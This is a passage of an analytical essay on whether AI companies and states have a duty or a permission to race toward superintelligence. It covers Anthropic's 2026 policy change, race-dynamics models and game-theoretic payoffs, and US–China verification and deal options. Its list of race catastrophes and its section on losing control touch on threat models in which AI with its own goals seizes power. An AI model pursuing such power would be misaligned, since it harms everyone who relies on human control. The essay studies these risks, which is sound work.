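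According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with steps it would take regardless of what its competitors did and a longer list it recommended for the whole industry. It explained that one company might not be able to achieve some safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments.

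Anthropic's new policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the world could become "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage, along with a remark by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defense of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a comparable clause.

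Anthropic's reasoning is consistent, but its argument for entering the race is now also an argument for never leaving. By that argument, the company should continue even with the odds in Carlsmith's example, where the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds the technology and 60 percent if a rival does. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to stop if building AI safely proved impossible. Competitors would presumably still be building AI then, and the new policy warns against pausing alone in that situation.

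These positions could be reconciled if a leading company's decision to stop would be alarming enough to change what governments and competitors do. That seems likely, even if the risk were well below 50 percent. A pause would then do more than remove one careful competitor, so Anthropic's warning leaves out the most important effect a pause could have.

Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore say in advance what would make them stop. The argument's premises imply that a builder should stop if its rivals have become as careful as it is, if the harm from its speeding up the field outweighs the benefit of its care, or if its rivals have stopped and it can verify this. These conditions are hard to measure, but a company could publish its estimates and let outsiders challenge them. A company that would carry on after all its rivals had verifiably stopped is relying on the benefits of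 AI, not on the argument that someone worse will build it, and has to defend the risk on that ground.

### A duty or a permission?

MacAskill says that his paper concerns which careers do the most good, not which ones people have a duty to choose. This matters because an argument from replaceability can easily show that a job is permissible without showing that anyone must take it. If taking the job would lower the total risk, a person has a reason to take it. That reason would become a duty only if they also knew that taking the job would require little sacrifice, that they had no better way of reducing the risk, and that nobody equally careful would take it in their place.

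Builders argue that they are not making things worse because others would build the technology anyway. To show that they have a duty to build it, they must also argue that nobody else would supply the needed care. Both claims can be true, but the second becomes harder to believe as the number of careful people in the field grows. A safety researcher may therefore have a stronger reason to join a company with little safety expertise than one with a great deal. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry most about AI, though he thinks his own work fits best there.

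Most people who want AI to go well can also help without building it. They can study safety at a university, work for a regulator or investigate companies as journalists. All of these may meet the same imperfect duty to reduce the danger, so nobody in particular has a duty to found or join an AI company. But if only one person knew how to make a dangerous system safe, and could do so only from inside the company building it, that person might well have a duty to work there for as long as it took. That duty would not extend to making the system more powerful.

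Permission to build on this basis is also conditional. A company that entered the race because it would be more careful has to stay more careful, even if that means losing the lead. If it cuts the same corners as its rivals to keep up, premise 2 is no longer true of it, and it loses its reason for being in the race.

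## A state's duty to win an AI race

A company that can no longer build carefully can leave the race, but a government can't give up responsibility for its citizens. If it let an enemy be the first to acquire a weapon that nobody could resist, its citizens could fairly say that it had failed them. The strongest claims of a duty to build advanced AI are therefore about states.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this passage as the essence of the view it opposes. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan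 Project to reach AGI first.

Alexander Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska extend the duty to engineers in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley owes its rise to American support, so its engineers are obliged to help defend the country. In their view, America's adversaries will keep building AI weapons while Americans debate whether to build them.

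American politicians of both parties talk about AI as a contest to be won. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing from May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a more recent slogan of President Trump's, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

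The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government must protect its citizens from foreign domination.
2. Whoever builds advanced AI first may be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A hostile rival is racing to build it first.
4. So the government must build it before the rival does.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but it applies to every government. If it gives the United States a duty to win, it gives China one too, and they can't both win. At most, each has a duty to try, and Americans who accept the argument must also accept that Chinese leaders who race are doing their duty. Many of these Americans would not accept that, because their real goal is for a democracy to win. That goal needs a different argument, with the further premise that an American victory would be much better for the world.

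The argument has a precedent in the ethics of war. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argued that states have a duty to use drones. His premise was that someone who orders another person to do something good must not expose them to deadly danger if a safer method would work as well. A commander wrongs a soldier by sending them to defuse a bomb by hand when a robot could do it. So if a war is just and a drone can carry out a mission as well as a piloted aircraft, the state should send the drone.

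The duty Strawser defends is much narrower than a duty to win an AI race. It concerns technology that already works and a goal that is already justified, and his principle rules out methods that would make the world worse. A drone protects the pilot without necessarily endangering anybody else, but a race to superintelligence could kill the people the state is trying to protect. The same concern about unnecessary risk might therefore forbid the race.

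### What the case for racing assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state races when its decisions about the most advanced AI mainly serve the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. They list four assumptions behind this policy:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world.
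3. The nation's security and prosperity depend on which state gains that advantage.
4. Another state is racing, or probably will.

The speed of progress in 2026 has made assumption 1 much easier to accept. Assumption 2 is more doubtful. Each new generation of AI may be only somewhat better than the last, so a state might have to be many generations ahead to overwhelm a rival. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind any American superintelligence, so the United States could not keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the bomb.

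People who accept assumption 2 can reply that AI may soon speed up its own development. If research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. That might well be decisive, but only if the leader could keep its work secret and its data centers running for those six months. Security experts have rated defenses against the theft of AI models on a scale from one to five, where five would stop even a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach two or three. A rival with enough chips could catch up by stealing the leader's model, and a rival without them could still try sabotage.

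Even if assumption 3 is true, a state doesn't serve its citizens by winning a race that ruins them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of catastrophe that fast development could cause:

- AI with goals of its own seizes power.
- People who control obedient AI use it to dominate others.
- A state that expects to lose the race starts a war to stop the leader.
- Many smaller disruptions together bring down the institutions societies rely on.
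- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they can no longer take them back.

Technical work on alignment addresses only the first of these. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 23 percent, and solving alignment completely would reduce it only to about 19 percent. Protection against the rest depends largely on laws, treaties and changes in people's habits, and a race leaves little time for any of them.

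A race also weakens the safety research that its supporters count on. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models to make the next one safe. Supporters of racing answer that researchers need very capable systems to study, and Bostrom makes a similar case for pausing late. But pausing is hardest for a state that believes its survival depends on being first.

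### Why rivals take risks they would rather avoid

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score for skill minus safety builds the AI first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

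Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

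If this formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still face a 60 percent chance of disaster. All the teams would be better off if everyone took full precautions, but a team that did so alone would probably lose.

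Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. For two bitter enemies with μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if they know their own skill, and it stays at 67 percent if they also know each other's. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team has to take enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. Between bitter enemies, a leader who is 0.8 ahead runs a 20 percent risk of disaster, and one who is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk.

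This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can give up some of that lead to work on safety. But the model sets the size of the lead at random, whereas a real state that tries to widen its lead may provoke its rival into trying harder. The model also leaves out bargaining, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest could help in practice through agreements, shared discoveries and joint projects.

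### The bigger the prize, the bigger the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume for the sake of argument, as the racers do, that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat even a nuclear-armed state, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then be catastrophically dangerous for the states that took part.

One danger of a race is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China's leaders would see it as a threat to their country's existence and might attack its data centers before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but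 it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and Soviet spies got inside even the original Manhattan Project. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

This argument leaves out governments that are only half convinced, which can think AI is worth billions without thinking it is worth attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over work that looks harmless, but they add that the danger would grow if leaders saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It might fight China anyway over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

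Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system could give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to respond, and that would also leave its makers very little time to learn how to control something stronger than every army.

The last danger is to democracy. The few people who controlled such a system would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Aschenbrenner hopes that the US Constitution's checks and balances would hold. But those checks depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse illegal orders, and AI systems in their place would refuse only if somebody had built them to. This is the most serious problem for people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy.

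Supporters of racing could avoid much of this by claiming that AI will give its first owner only a modest advantage. But then losing would also be less terrible, so taking large risks to win would be harder to justify.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a self-interested state might sometimes build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they should build it. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, they should hold back, even though the agreement might fail.

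### A game between two states

A game with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Two states each choose to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to each, losing 20, mutual restraint 70 and catastrophe 0. If both race, there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Otherwise each is equally likely to win, so racing is worth 0.5 × (100 + 20) / 2 = 30 to each. A state that races alone can be more careful, which lowers the risk. The table shows what each choice is worth to one state if the risk of catastrophe with a lone racer is 10 or 40 percent.

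| One state's choice | 10% risk, rival holds back | 10% risk, rival races | 40% risk, rival holds back | 40% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70 | 18 | 70 | 12 |
| Race | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

If the lone racer's risk is 10 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 30 each, although they would have got 70 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 40 percent, a state does better by racing if its rival races and by holding back if its rival holds back, which is the stag hunt that Carlsmith described. The game changes from one to the other at 30 percent, where racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint.

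In the second case, a state should hold back if it is more than about 64 percent sure that the other will. With Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, which are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, the threshold is only about 11 percent. They therefore think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. That is true with their payoffs, but with less favorable ones a state would need fairly good evidence that the other would hold back.

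Inspections can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided they catch cheating early. Suppose a state that discovers its rival racing can still join in before it is too late, so that a detected cheater gets 30 instead of 90. Cheating is then worth less on average than the 70 from restraint if the chance of detection is more than one in three. A government that believes racing is safe enough to be tempting therefore still has a reason to want inspectors, as long as they inspect its rival too.

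The case for racing against a rival who is already racing depends on how bad losing would be. If losing were worth 40 instead of 20, and a lone racer's risk were 10 percent, holding back would be worth 36 and joining 35. Joining makes the state more likely to win, but it raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 50 percent. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the Manhattan Project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. People who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War thought losing was worth no more than catastrophe. A government that claims a duty to race on its citizens' behalf should find out which view they hold.

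A state should also ask what its citizens would gain from winning. If victory had an even chance of putting them at the mercy of a few people at home, and that were as bad for them as losing, winning would be worth 60 to them instead of 100. Racing alone at a 10 percent risk would then be worth 54, less than the 70 from mutual restraint.

These payoffs count only one state's citizens. The two states' combined payoff is 140 if both hold back, 108 if one races alone at a 10 percent risk, and 60 if both race. Only a state's special duty to its own people can therefore justify racing while its rival holds back. States do have such duties, but these don't usually allow a state to impose a 10 percent risk of death on other people, and its own citizens would face the same risk.

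### Is the rival racing?

The Manhattan Project began partly because physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German officials decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Americans didn't know this and kept hurrying for more than two years. In November 1944, a mission to find out what German scientists had achieved captured papers in Strasbourg showing that they had barely started. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, told an American officer it was wonderful that they would not have to use their own bomb. By Goudsmit's account, the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

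Joseph Rotblat left the project because of news from his British superior, James Chadwick. He had already heard a different reason for building the bomb. At a dinner in March 1944, he recalled, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. A state can start racing because of one rival and continue because of another, so leaders who claim a duty to race should say which rival they mean.

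American politicians made a similar mistake around 1960, when they warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful. Western governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet biological weapons program, missing most of a huge secret effort for years.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom could benefit from lighter regulation or government contracts. He found no support for it in China's public statements or in what is known about its investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that many developers let anyone download their models. The two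 writers would expect neither in a real race. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy aimed at long-term economic development. The AI plan that China's government issued in August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI.

Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* describes China as pursuing "AGI supremacy" and predicts that national interests will override international solutions. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry in 2025, and Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI experts to avoid visiting the United States. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence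 the ultimate goal. Wu doesn't speak for the government, and the bank's support was for the whole AI industry, so none of this shows a state program to reach AGI first. But American restrictions limit China's supply of advanced chips, so its slower pace may reflect its capabilities more than its goals.

Despite the slogans, it is also unclear whether the United States is racing. A state that was racing would try to keep its best chips from its rival, yet the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Still, Chinese leaders could reasonably take the earlier restrictions as evidence that the United States was racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces those restrictions to officials under President Biden who came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built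 it first would dominate permanently. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could provoke China into joining one it has not yet joined.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another meeting in or by November but did not promise to limit anything. The agreement is weak evidence against a race, because a state that was racing would also want to hear about accidents in its rival's laboratories.

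Outsiders could look for better signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. The case for premise 3 would be much stronger if Chinese laboratories stopped releasing models, their best researchers disappeared from public life, and the government moved large numbers of chips from companies to its own project. As of December 2026, Chinese companies still release the best downloadable models.

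### Trying for a deal first

Amodei and Lifland agree that it would be bad for China's government to build superintelligence first, but Lifland thinks this is a reason to seek an agreement before anything else. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone can't last long enough. He wants a pause before negotiations, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.

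A pause could raise China's trust in a way that a speech could not, because it requires a sacrifice. In the game with a 40 percent risk, a signal that raised Chinese leaders' confidence in American restraint from 50 to 70 percent would change their best choice from racing to holding back. But the pause would have to be visible to China and slow research. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He prefers to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which should be easier to verify than a promise to be careful.

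Pausing first also uses up some of the American lead. If the lead were nine months, six months of talks during which China kept working would leave only three. If the talks then failed, the two countries would resume the race closer together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race is the most dangerous. Lifland answers that the United States would then also try to slow China down. That would take effective chip controls, so loosening them before negotiations would weaken this fallback plan.

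Experts also disagree about whether the two countries could verify a deal. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill suited to AGI. Katzke and Futerman agree that it would fail for AI in general, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones and would see too many other secrets. They think a ban on developing superintelligence would be easier to check, because it would cover only the very largest training projects, which need enormous data centers, and no country's economy would yet depend on the banned systems. Better algorithms could eventually let developers do the same work on ordinary hardware, so such a ban would probably work for some years but not permanently.

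Instead of a deal, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might also gain some time. But as companies get better at resisting cyberattacks, the threat would increasingly depend on missiles, and a government might fire them at a data center because it misunderstood what was happening inside. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so this would be a very dangerous way to enforce restraint.

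Rival states can share safety methods without trusting each other. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb launched by mistake would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same holds for methods of controlling AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States could publish such methods during the talks, and even if the talks failed. This would lower the risk to its citizens whoever won the race. But some of these methods also make AI more useful, so officials would have to decide which ones to hold back.

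Since Lifland would have the United States resume development if the talks failed, American leaders would have to decide beforehand what counted as failure. They might, for example, count the talks as failed if China did not admit inspectors to its largest data centers within six months, or if it started a bigger training run in the meantime. Otherwise an administration that already wanted to race could declare failure after the first difficult meeting.
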